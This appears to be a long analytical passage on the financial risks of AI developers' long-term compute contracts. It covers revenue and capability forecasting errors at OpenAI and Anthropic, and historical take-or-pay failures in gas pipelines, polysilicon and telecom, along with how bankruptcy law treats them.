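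None of this proves that the accounts are right. Rajgopal warns that rents swing with shortages and gluts, so rents at any one time can mislead in either direction, and that a chip can be in full use and still be a bad investment. Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument, that a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. Even on the accounting schedule alone, an H100 bought in 2023 and written off over six years has to keep earning until 2029. theCUBE Research expects chips bought for training to be used for other work later, but thinks Nvidia's faster releases will shorten their useful lives from six years to about five.

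A developer with a five-year lease takes on most of the owner's risk that the chips will lose their value early. If they do so after three years, the owner still collects rent for the other two, and anyone who has lent money against the chips can still be repaid from that rent.

### Better models raise demand and cut prices

New models affect the value of reserved compute in two ways. They make AI useful for more work, so customers need more chips, and they let competitors sell last year's abilities for much less.

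The effect on demand was visible in early 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter. SemiAnalysis argues that the effect will continue, because users get five to ten times as much value from AI tools as they pay for them, and rents would have to rise a long way before users cut back. The firm bases that estimate largely on its own enthusiastic use of Claude, and it earns money from arranging chip rentals. Still, rents kept rising for months after it made the argument.

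The effect is also visible in prices. Silicon Data's token index, a usage-weighted average of what customers pay across open and proprietary models, fell from $0.79 to $0.65 per million tokens in the week to November 21, 2026. Part of the drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models while list prices stayed the same. A developer that loses those customers is at least as badly off as if it had cut its prices.

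Cheap open models push up the rent for a GPU-hour, because running them adds to demand for chips. But they also limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge for the tokens produced in that hour, because customers have an alternative to Claude or ChatGPT. A developer that loses business to them might be able to sublet its spare chips. SemiAnalysis has heard of renters splitting up their clusters and subletting them, but a contract may not allow it, and a general slump in demand would cut rents and token prices together.

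Demand has so far kept H100 rents higher than they were two years ago, even though newer chips do the same work for less and the price of a given level of ability has collapsed. The leading developers have also kept much of their pricing power. SemiAnalysis was paying about $5 per million tokens in early 2026, several times Silicon Data's average for the whole market in November. The comparison is rough because the figures are months apart and cover different mixes of tokens. Anthropic's wide margin over its serving costs also suggests that rivals can't easily undercut it.

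Higher rents help a developer only on the compute it has already reserved. It pays more for any additional compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

Companies that run models for other businesses often use open models that any competitor can also run. Nishball and colleagues found that these companies refuse to sign compute contracts longer than a year and would rather go without chips, while AI developers accept terms of three years or more.

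## How well can AI capabilities, demand and revenue be forecast?

A developer that reserves compute for 2030 relies on an estimate of how much AI it can sell that year. A few shorter-range estimates are now old enough to compare with actual results.

### Plans and results

Outsiders know OpenAI's recent targets only from press reports of its internal figures. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives its 2025 revenue. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) covers its sales in November 2026, and *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) covers its cash burn, or how much more cash it spends than it takes in. Reuters reported an older OpenAI projection in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out.

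The table's Anthropic forecasts are the most optimistic projection The Information reported in February 2025 and the range Amodei gave at the DealBook Summit that December. *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (Goldman Sachs, 2025) compared analysts' estimates of spending by the largest cloud companies with the actual totals.

| Quantity | Date of forecast | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome against forecast |
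|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue in 2024 | December 2022 | two years | $1 billion | about $3.7 billion | +270% |
| Cloud companies' capital spending in 2024, and again in 2025 | start of each year | one year | up about 20% | up more than 50% | at least +25% |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | not public | probably a year or less | $10 billion | $13 billion | +30% |
| Anthropic's revenue in 2027, best case | February 2025 | nearly three years | $34.5 billion | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | about a year early |
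| Anthropic's annualised revenue in 2026 | December 2025 | one year | $20 billion to $50 billion | $68 billion by the third quarter | 36% above the top of the range |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | not public | probably a year or less | about $62 billion | about $50 billion | −20% |
| OpenAI's cash burn in 2026 | not public | probably a year or less | about $25 billion | about $45 billion expected | +80% |

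OpenAI went from beating its revenue target by 30% to missing one by 20% in about a year. In October it had tried to calm investors with a target for annualised revenue (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*). Annualised revenue was then flat for two months.

Annualised revenue is an imprecise measure because a company can calculate it from a quarter's, a month's or a single day's sales. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini which it uses. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualised, yet press reports put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion when that quarter ended. Both figures can be right if sales rose during the quarter, but the gap between them is as large as the miss in November. That miss is probably real, since OpenAI presumably measured its target and its result in the same way. But someone comparing a target from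 one report with a result from another could easily find a miss that didn't happen.

OpenAI's forecast of its 2026 cash burn rose by 80%, from $25 billion to $45 billion, but the percentage error in its spending was much smaller. Burn is spending minus revenue, so with expected revenue of about $35 billion, the two forecasts imply spending of about $60 billion and $80 billion, an increase of a third. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) attributes the higher burn to a sharp acceleration in spending in the second half of the year. An error of a third is still large for costs, which a company controls much more directly than its sales.

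### What Anthropic's "80x" quarter means

Anthropic's best-known forecasting error was to underestimate demand. Amodei told a developer conference in May 2026 that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter, on an annualised basis, and that this was why the company was having "difficulties with compute" (Fortune, 2026). He said Anthropic had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth (CEOInterviews, *Dario Amodei on company growth*).

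Anthropic's demand grew at an annualised rate of eighty-fold, which means it roughly tripled in three months (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). Tenfold annual growth, the top of the company's planning range, would have been a 78% increase over the quarter. Anthropic therefore finished the quarter with about two-thirds more demand than it would have had at that rate. New compute takes more than a year to arrive, so ordering more could not fix the shortage in time, and Anthropic rented capacity from SpaceX.

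Anthropic did not sustain that growth rate. On the figures Rijo quotes, its revenue grew about 12-fold, from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.96 billion a year later, modestly above its tenfold upper limit. Annualising growth from single quarters gives very different results, 36-fold for the second quarter and 4.6-fold for the third.

A planner who extrapolated the first quarter's trend in May would have ordered far too much compute. Relying on the original range would have left the planner short for months, though it would have been roughly right by autumn. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but Anthropic hasn't published results for that quarter.

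### OpenAI's changing compute target

OpenAI has revised its spending plans by hundreds of billions of dollars in less than a year.

| Date | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about $1.4 trillion | eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | to 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | about $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |
| August 2026 | about $750 billion | to 2030 | $150 billion |

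Stan (2026) reports the February and July figures in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* and warns that they may not cover the same things. OpenAI described the February figure as compute and the July one as computing power and infrastructure. The November figure was a total of announced commitments running into the 2030s, so only the yearly averages are comparable. Even those assume that each of the later plans covers five years and that spending is the same every year.

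If the February and July figures cover the same spending, at least one of them will be wrong by about 18% or more, whatever OpenAI ends up spending. Part of the difference may be because the figures were meant for different audiences. OpenAI gave investors the lower figure when it was presenting itself as more moderate, and it prepared the higher one for a computing deal, where higher expected spending would make it a more attractive customer.

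The meaning of the $750 billion figure is also unclear. It was OpenAI's spending plan in August, but in December Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) described the same amount as infrastructure commitments, which would be much harder to cut.

Between May and July, OpenAI also lowered its projected cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Spending can rise while burn falls because OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction. By December, OpenAI expected to burn $85 billion in 2026 and 2027, about 31% of what it had projected in July for all five years.

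These projections depend on revenue growing very fast. OpenAI expects about $105 billion in 2027, three times its 2026 revenue. If its annualised revenue is still $50 billion in December 2026, sales will have to grow about 11% in every month of 2027 to reach that total, bringing annualised revenue to about $175 billion by the end of the year. The July presentation put 2030 revenue at $350 billion, which would require slower growth of about 49% a year after 2027, provided OpenAI first reaches $105 billion.

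### Forecasts from outside the companies

Analysts' estimates of AI spending were at least 25% too low two years running, even though the big cloud companies announce their budgets. The companies bought more chips and buildings than analysts expected, partly in anticipation of demand that hadn't arrived, so we can learn little from the errors about what customers wanted.

Forecasts of a developer's revenue often start from its contracts. 22V Research (2026) pieced together Anthropic's deals and estimated that its capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. It then projected revenue from that capacity, "taking 'demand' as a given". The capacity estimate is useful, but the revenue projection is circular as evidence about sales, because Anthropic signed the contracts based on its own demand forecast. The projection therefore gives lenders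 no independent check on that forecast.

Even if 22V is right about the capacity, revenue remains very uncertain. Anthropic started 2026 with about 2 gigawatts and $9 billion of annualised revenue, or $4.5 billion per gigawatt. By the third quarter, annualised revenue had reached $68 billion, which is $13.6 billion per gigawatt if Anthropic already had all 5 gigawatts that Parekh expects for 2026. Thirty gigawatts would bring in $135 billion a year at the first ratio and about $410 billion at the second.

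Other outside projections vary as widely. Cape Fear Advisors' higher figure for Anthropic's next four quarters, which assumes that the third quarter's growth continues, is 2.4 times its lower one. Profit is even harder to forecast. After the third quarter ended, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Mowshowitz quoted those figures five days before Anthropic published its own. Bloomberg's revenue figure was within 1% of Anthropic's, but the published margin was 15%.

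Signs of demand can also reverse quickly. Chip rents rose for most of 2026, and developers and neoclouds cited a chip shortage as a reason to sign contracts. But in early December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

### How predictable are the models themselves?

Capability has been easier to forecast than revenue, at least over a year or so. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The tasks are mostly software work. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour and had been doubling roughly every seven months. Extending that trend by 20 months gives about seven hours for November 2026.

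The actual figure was up to 27 hours, nearly four times as long as forecast. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. The newer figure comes from a harder set of tasks, so the comparison is approximate, but the forecast was clearly too low.

Small differences in doubling time make long forecasts nearly useless. Starting from 27 hours, a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 270 hours after one year, and a seven-month doubling time gives about 90. After three years, the faster trend reaches about 14 years of full-time work and the slower one about six months. Both the models and the methods used to test them would have changed long before then.

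Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has been steadier. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above that trend and five points above the previous record. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate, which is a small surprise compared with the errors in the revenue forecasts.

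Experts disagree much more about the next few years. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028. The term means AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. In a debate hosted that month by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation of work was 2040.

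Those forecasts concern different events, so part of the gap comes from definitions. The rest of the gap matters a lot for a contract. If Legg is right, Minimal AGI will probably arrive before the last of Anthropic's pending leases starts. If Erdil's median forecast is right, full automation will come after all three of Anthropic's cloud minimums have ended, when only some building and power contracts will still be running.

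### From a better model to a sale

OpenAI's results in the autumn are the clearest example of how an accurate capability forecast can fail to predict revenue. In mid-November, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2's record score on the Capabilities Index. OpenAI therefore had one of the two best models in the world, but its revenue was flat.

The Wall Street Journal, which Forlini cites, put part of the blame on GPT-6.2's poor reception. One early tester praised its ability to operate a computer but "genuinely hated" other things about it, and didn't recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Benchmarks miss much of what makes people choose a model. But GPT-6.2 came out in November, so it can't explain why revenue was already flat in October.

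Rivals were improving at the same time. Google's Neon was taking market share by late November, according to data from OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models. Amazon had just released Ergo, a cheap open model. A developer can forecast its own progress quite well and still lose sales, because customers compare its models with its rivals' models.

Prices also affect how much revenue AI capabilities generate. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contract discounts had reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. The actual loss could be smaller, because lower prices may have led customers to use more. The effect could become much larger if competitors start a serious price war, and Anthropic lists lower token prices among its risks.

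Adoption has been even harder to predict, because much of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers spending far more. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. Customers can't keep increasing their spending at that rate. A company that spends $10 million on AI may well be willing to spend $90 million, but it would have to be very large, or save a great deal of money by using AI, to spend $810 million the year after.

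Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported that customers were starting to check what they were getting for their money. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. One consultant described a client that accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month. If this second-hand story is accurate, the mistake was worth about 4% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue and presumably won't be repeated. A forecaster who sees only total revenue can't distinguish such one-time spending from lasting demand.

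Budgets also vary by type of customer. OpenAI told Fortune that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, but its total annualised revenue stopped growing over the next two months.

Government restrictions and developers' own safety policies can hold back sales of a model that already exists. In its November prospectus, Anthropic warned that its models "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, which would bring extra safety requirements. Faster progress could therefore make revenue less certain in the short run.

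Suppose a developer's revenue is the amount of work customers give to AI, times the developer's share of that work, times the price it charges. If each can be 25% above or below its forecast, revenue could be anywhere from 42% of the forecast (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) to 195% (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25). Both extremes are unlikely because all three would have to miss in the same direction, but the three aren't independent. For example, a rival with a better and cheaper model would cut both the developer's share and its price.

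### How a small error grows

An error in annual growth compounds. If a company expects growth of g a year and gets h, its revenue after n years is off by a factor of

((1 + h) / (1 + g))ⁿ

Suppose a developer with $68 billion of annual revenue, Anthropic's level in the third quarter, forecasts 50% annual growth and is wrong by only ten percentage points.

| Actual growth | After one year | After three years | After five years |
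|---|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | $95 billion (7% below forecast) | $187 billion (19% below) | $366 billion (29% below) |
| 50% a year, as forecast | $102 billion | $230 billion | $516 billion |
| 60% a year | $109 billion (7% above) | $279 billion (21% above) | $713 billion (38% above) |

The gap between the slow and fast cases is $14 billion after one year and $347 billion after five. For comparison, Anthropic's contracts will cost an average of roughly $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. Assuming an error of only ten points is also generous to forecasters, since Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in one quarter.

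The table assumes that growth misses the forecast in the same direction every year. If the misses were random, some would cancel out, and the typical error would grow with the square root of the number of years, reaching about 15% after five years instead of 29% to 38%. OpenAI beat its forecasts for 2024 and 2025 and then fell short in late 2026, which suggests that errors can persist for a couple of years and then reverse. Two or three years of results are too few to show which pattern is more common.

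Developers update their forecasts every quarter, which helps with the next order but not with contracts they have already signed. Those contracts depend on the forecast made at signing. For a five-year chip lease with a wait of a year or more before delivery, that forecast has to hold up for at least six years.

### Would the next error also be on the low side?

Until late 2026, forecasts of AI revenue, spending and capability were mostly too low. OpenAI and Anthropic both outgrew their early projections, analysts underestimated the cloud companies' spending, and capabilities improved faster than METR's original trend. This record doesn't necessarily mean that a developer should order more than its forecast calls for.

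Forecasters adjust after being wrong, so the caution in old forecasts may not carry over to new contracts. Anthropic kept its compute commitments at 12 to 13 times its annualised revenue during 2026 while that revenue grew more than sevenfold, so its new contracts start from a much higher base.

Tenfold growth from $9 billion requires $81 billion of new annual sales, while tenfold growth from $68 billion requires $612 billion. Anthropic told investors that it expects its growth rate "to decline over time and to fluctuate from period to period", as Herrera and Kahn reported. It also wrote that it has to expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. Both can be true, but the company has less room for error than it had a year earlier.

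The record is also less varied than it looks. Most of it comes from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, during one boom, and one surge in demand for AI coding tools probably explains several of the entries. It also overrepresents developers that succeeded, because the press has had much less reason to report the early projections of companies that failed to find customers.

Michael Levine, who buys AI tools as chief financial officer of the crypto company Fireblocks, told Axios, "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space". He said any company could overtake the rest with its next product. AI developers and their suppliers have made such bets on a very large scale. About $449 billion of the $900.9 billion in commitments that EconoTimes reports for Anthropic falls due after 2030, and nobody has yet been able to check an AI revenue forecast made that far ahead. ChatGPT has been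 on sale for less than four years, and in that time there has been no long recession, no period in which every large developer had idle chips at once, and no multi-year fall in a leading developer's revenue.

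## What happens when a long take-or-pay contract turns out to be a mistake?

In March 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dropped a planned expansion of its flagship data-centre site in Abilene, Texas. The decision seems to have cost OpenAI little or nothing, because it had never signed a lease for the extra buildings.

Crusoe, a data-centre developer, is constructing eight buildings at the site, and Oracle is equipping them with Nvidia chips for OpenAI. From mid-2025, the three companies discussed expanding the site from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2.0. Insurance Journal (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, calls these plans tentative. The talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing demand forecasts, then collapsed. The Information reported that OpenAI had turned down the expansion several weeks before the news came out.

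OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, wrote that the company "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* suggests OpenAI may have wanted sites better suited to newer chips. OpenAI kept the eight buildings, and Oracle's 2025 agreement to develop 4.5 gigawatts for it stayed on track. OpenAI was not cutting back overall, since in August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026).

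Crusoe had to find another tenant. To keep AMD's chips out of the new buildings, Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it court Meta. Three weeks after the first reports, Crusoe announced instead that it would build two buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant for Microsoft, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (2026). Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) projects that the site will cost $25.5 billion and supply 672 megawatts to computing equipment by late 2027.

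In 2023 Microsoft agreed to rent Oracle's chips for the AI version of Bing. It recently declined to renew and has been switching the capacity off because the older Nvidia chips no longer met its specifications, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). Oracle says other customers are renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20% above the original price. Both accounts can be true, since chips that don't suit Microsoft may suit a smaller company.

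Microsoft also passed up an optional 700 megawatts at a Texas campus planned by the neocloud Nscale, while keeping the part it had signed for (EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026)). It asked another neocloud, IREN, for a different network design, which pushed delivery from the end of 2026 to January or possibly late February. The delayed capacity would bring in more than $4 billion a year, according to 财联社's *微软据报逐步终止甲骨文算力租约* (2026), so each month's delay postpones more than $330 million in revenue. Crusoe paused a Wyoming data centre after failing to win customers including Google (Collins's *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (2026)).

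None of these buyers had to get out of a signed contract for capacity it had already received, but companies in older industries have had to do so many times.

### The choices open to a buyer

Suppose a developer owes $1 billion a year for three more years, for chips that would now rent for $400 million a year. Its cheapest option is often to keep using the chips, as long as they earn more than they cost to run.

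If the developer has no use for the compute, it can sublet the capacity if the contract allows. At the market price, it would get back $1.2 billion over the three years and lose $1.8 billion.

The developer can also renegotiate. A supplier may accept a lower annual payment in exchange for a longer contract, such as $700 million a year for five years instead of $1 billion a year for three. The developer's yearly bill falls by 30%, but its total bill rises from $3.0 billion to $3.5 billion, and it has to keep older chips for two more years.

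The developer can also pay to end the contract early. The supplier would take the chips back and rent them out for $1.2 billion, so it needs $1.8 billion to come out even. If the supplier is certain that the developer can pay, it has little reason to take less. But if the developer went bankrupt, the supplier might collect only about $650 million of its $1.8 billion claim. That is about 36 cents on the dollar, roughly what many WorldCom bondholders recovered after 2002. A supplier that sees a 30% chance of bankruptcy can therefore expect to collect about $1.45 billion by refusing to settle, and should accept any offer above that.

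A buyer in trouble can therefore get out of its contract for less money than a healthy one. This advantage is hard to use, though, because a developer that convinces its suppliers it may fail will probably convince its customers and lenders too.

The last option is to stop paying. This usually leads to a lawsuit or a bankruptcy filing, and it can make several years of payments due at once. Anthropic has warned investors of that risk in its leases.

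### Gas pipelines, 1977 to 1995

American pipeline companies used to buy natural gas from producers, carry it and resell it to local utilities. Between 1977 and 1982, when gas was expensive, many of them signed long take-or-pay contracts. Columbia Gas, which supplied customers in 15 eastern states, wanted to avoid a repeat of the shortages of 1976 and 1977, according to the company history *Columbia Gas System Inc*. Producers had more bargaining power and insisted on take-or-pay terms. AI developers today similarly say they sign early to avoid shortages.

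The gas shortage turned into a glut in 1982. Higher prices had increased supply, while warm winters, a recession and cheap oil reduced demand. By the end of 1983, the pipelines' take-or-pay exposure exceeded $5 billion, according to the Solicitor General's Supreme Court brief in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Associated Gas Distributors* (1989).

At first, "minimum bills" partly protected the pipelines by requiring local utilities to pay part of a pipeline's costs even if they bought no gas from it. The federal regulator judged these bills anticompetitive and phased them out. From 1985 it also pushed pipelines to carry gas that utilities had bought directly from producers. This left the pipelines committed to fixed purchases while their customers could leave, which is close to Anthropic's position now.

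Most pipelines paid producers to release them from their contracts. The contracts usually let a pipeline make up a shortfall by taking extra gas over the next five years, but that helped little when it had too much gas every year. By the end of 1989, the pipelines had paid about $8.6 billion to settle $16 billion of existing liabilities and $28 billion of future ones, or just under 20 cents on the dollar. The regulator let them pass on much of this cost, so they bore 39% and their customers paid the rest. The producers lost less than the remaining 80 cents because they could sell the gas to someone else.

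Contracts to buy gas at high prices drove Columbia Gas into bankruptcy in 1991. That year it was paying as much as $6.70 per thousand cubic feet when the spot price had fallen as low as $1.30 (Los Angeles Times, *Columbia Gas Gets Court OK to Void Costly Contracts*). In June it warned that its losses on the contracts could exceed $1 billion, and it considered offering producers up to $600 million in IOUs to renegotiate (Los Angeles Times, *Columbia Gas Facing Loss of $1 Billion*). All the major rating agencies had rated its debt investment grade until that warning, which came about six weeks before it filed for bankruptcy (American Banker, *Columbia Gas files under Chapter 11*).

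The bankruptcy court soon let Columbia reject 4,141 contracts over the objections of several producers, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *COLUMBIA TO HALT HIGH COST GAS PURCHASES* (1991). Settling what Columbia owed the producers took four more years. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Columbia Gas FIles Bankruptcy Plans* describes a 1995 plan that set aside about $1.2 billion for them, twice what Columbia had offered before it filed for bankruptcy, though the two sums may not cover the same claims. Lenders to the parent company did better, under a plan that repaid $2.3 billion of debt plus $1.1 billion of interest.

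Thirteen years after the glut began, a related settlement with the regulator closed more than 100 regulatory proceedings and more than 40 court appeals (Public Utilities Fortnightly, *Columbia Gas Bankruptcy Moves Forward* (1995)).

### Solar companies and polysilicon

Polysilicon, the refined silicon that goes into most solar panels, was scarce in the mid-2000s, and panel makers signed contracts of ten years or more to secure it. SolarWorld, a German company, signed four with the American producer Hemlock, covering 2006 to 2019 at fixed prices. It also paid large sums in advance, which helped Hemlock fund an expansion that cost more than $4 billion.

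One of Hemlock's experts estimated that SolarWorld saved $509.1 million between 2006 and 2012 by paying less than the market price for polysilicon. But the spot price of polysilicon fell from more than $400 a kilogram in 2008 to less than $20 by the end of 2012, as subsidised Chinese factories expanded. Hemlock agreed to a temporary price cut in 2011. When the cut expired, SolarWorld refused to pay the original price, and Hemlock sued in March 2013.

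In *Hemlock Semiconductor Operations, LLC v. SolarWorld Industries Sachsen GmbH* (2017), the Sixth Circuit upheld a judgment of $793.5 million, of which $585.4 million was for remaining payments and the rest was interest. One of Hemlock's consultants had put its lost profits at only $378.8 million. Hemlock also faced obstacles to collecting the money. SolarWorld had long said that the judgment was unenforceable in Germany, according to PV Tech's *SolarWorld defiant after being ordered to pay US$763.5 million in damages*, and it filed for insolvency three months before the appeal court ruled.

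The Japanese company Kyocera had four polysilicon contracts with Hemlock that ran to the end of 2020. When it settled in November 2018, it had about $1.06 billion of purchases left under them, according to Bernreuter Research's *Kyocera reaches settlement on polysilicon contract with Hemlock*. To settle, it gave up its advance payment, handed over polysilicon it owned and paid Hemlock. Kyocera (2018) put its loss at about 51.1 billion yen, or roughly $450 million. That was 43% of what it still had to spend under the contracts, although it would have received polysilicon in return for that spending.

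Hemlock sued JA Solar, a Chinese manufacturer, in April 2016, and by November the two had renegotiated, agreeing on a new supply contract running to October 2026 (PV Tech, *JA Solar agrees to accept polysilicon supply contract with Hemlock* (2016)). Q-Cells, once a leading German solar company, went bankrupt in 2012, primarily because of its take-or-pay polysilicon contracts, according to PV Tech's *Kyocera makes a US$459 million polysilicon and US solar business downsizing impairment*.

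### Why American courts enforce these contracts

SolarWorld argued that the Chinese subsidies had made its contracts impracticable. US courts can excuse a company from a contract for that reason only if something unforeseen destroys a basic assumption that both sides made. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Michigan law, held that a stable market isn't such an assumption, since companies fix a price because they expect the market to move.

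The court relied on an earlier case in which a company losing more than $2 million a day still had to honour its contract. The judges also noted that SolarWorld could have asked for a clause requiring renegotiation if the price dropped far enough. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would have trouble arguing that cheaper chips or a rival's better model excused it from paying.

A buyer can also argue that paying for goods it doesn't take is a penalty, which American courts refuse to enforce. Suppliers usually reply that the buyer can keep its promise by either taking the goods or paying for them, so the payment isn't a punishment for breaking it. The Sixth Circuit was sceptical of that reply in *Hemlock Semiconductor Corp. v. Kyocera Corp.* (2018). The judges couldn't see why Kyocera would choose to pay full price and receive nothing, when Hemlock might save the cost of making the polysilicon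 or sell it elsewhere.

The court also noticed that Kyocera had no "make-up rights", which let a buyer who has paid for goods without taking them put that money towards later purchases. These rights are common in take-or-pay contracts that courts enforce. SolarWorld had lost partly because it never challenged the take-or-pay clauses. Kyocera did challenge them, and the court let its claim go forward without deciding whether the clauses were penalties. Kyocera settled three months later, so that question was never decided.

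A cloud minimum measured over the whole contract works much like a make-up right, because the developer can catch up after a slow year. A yearly minimum without any credit would be easier to challenge, especially if the supplier had rented the idle machines to someone else. Even so, a developer would be unwise to count on this argument, because Kyocera won only the right to keep making it.

### Telecom companies around 2001

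In the late 1990s, telecom companies expected internet traffic to grow enormously and rushed to build and lease fibre-optic lines. They used two main kinds of long contract. Under a lease, the customer paid over time, often whether or not it used the line. Under an indefeasible right of use, the customer bought capacity on a cable for most of the cable's working life, typically 20 years or more, and usually paid up front.

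Traffic grew, but capacity grew much faster, and on some routes prices fell by more than half in a year. WorldCom, a large American phone company, had signed many long leases that required it to pay for capacity it wasn't using. Its executives hid part of the cost by recording it as investment. When the fraud came to light in June 2002, it was initially put at $3.8 billion. The company filed for bankruptcy the next month and emerged in April 2004. Many of its bondholders received about 36 cents on the dollar, in new bonds and shares.

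Global Crossing, which built undersea cables and sold rights to use them, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12.4 billion of debt. It had also swapped capacity with other carriers, which let both sides report sales without finding an outside customer. It took almost two years to emerge from bankruptcy, and a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of it.

Customers who had paid up front couldn't save money by defaulting, since the seller already had their cash. An AI developer that prepays a neocloud is in the same position for the prepaid part of its contract.

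### How bankruptcy changes the bill

A court can't make an insolvent company pay everything it owes under a contract. Section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company keep or reject each of its unfinished contracts, with the court's approval. Judges generally approve a rejection that makes business sense. The company still has to pay for whatever it keeps using.

The law treats a rejected contract as if the company had broken it just before it filed for bankruptcy. The supplier can claim damages, normally reduced by what it can earn from another customer, but lenders with collateral are paid first, and the supplier shares what is left with the other unsecured creditors. Instead of rejecting a contract priced below the market, the company can sell it, usually even if the contract forbids a transfer.

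Bankruptcy law also limits a landlord's claim for future rent on land or buildings to one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term (up to three years), whichever is greater. Landlords can claim unpaid rent from before the bankruptcy on top of that.

Suppose a developer rejects a 20-year lease at $100 million a year with 16 years left. It had promised $1.6 billion, but the landlord can claim at most 2.4 years of rent, or $240 million. At 36 cents on the dollar, the landlord would collect about $86 million. (If the rent rises every year, the claim also depends on whether the court applies the 15% to the time left or to the rent left, and courts disagree about that.)

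The cap doesn't cover cloud contracts or leased chips. If the developer also had a chip lease with $1.6 billion left to pay and the owner could re-rent the chips for half of that, the owner's claim would be $800 million, more than three times the landlord's. The cap could let a bankrupt developer shed its longest commitments, the building leases, fairly cheaply. If a contract bundles space with power and cooling, the parties might dispute whether it is a building lease.

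Bankruptcy can still wipe out a developer's owners, as it did the shareholders of WorldCom and Global Crossing. The developer might also lose researchers and customers within weeks, and they are worth far more to it than its servers.

### How compute compares

Fortunately for AI developers, someone else can usually use the compute they don't want. In Abilene, for example, Crusoe had a new tenant within weeks. Hemlock's contracts, by contrast, prohibited SolarWorld from reselling its polysilicon. Compute contracts vary on whether developers can sublet, but even where they can't, a supplier such as Microsoft can use returned chips for its own AI products, so it may settle for less than a company with no use for them.

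Polysilicon prices fell more than 95% in about four years, while H100 rents fell 44% and then recovered most of the loss. A developer that wanted to leave its contract in October 2025 would have been better off waiting six months.

An idle GPU-hour can't be sold later, unlike gas left in the ground. A producer whose customer refused gas in 1983 could still sell it in 1990, but a chip owner that takes a year to replace a customer on a five-year lease loses a fifth of that lease.

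Very large blocks of compute also have few potential takers, since OpenAI and Anthropic hold most of the signed contracts. If Anthropic needed only half of the 9.5 gigawatts that Parekh expects it to have in 2027, it would have to find takers for the other half, which is about seven times the computing capacity of the Abilene expansion. Few companies besides Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI could take even one site the size of that expansion, and Microsoft is already becoming more selective.

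In a general slump, the companies that might take over a developer's unwanted compute would have spare chips of their own. Something similar happened in solar, where SolarWorld, Kyocera, JA Solar and Q-Cells were all stuck with expensive polysilicon in the same few years. If only one developer stumbles because a rival has a better model, the rival will probably want the developer's chips. Abilene fits this easier case, because Microsoft took the site during a shortage.

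A developer also has no regulator to spread its losses across its customers, as the pipelines had when their customers paid 61% of the settlements. Anthropic could try to raise its prices, but most of its customers could switch to a competitor.

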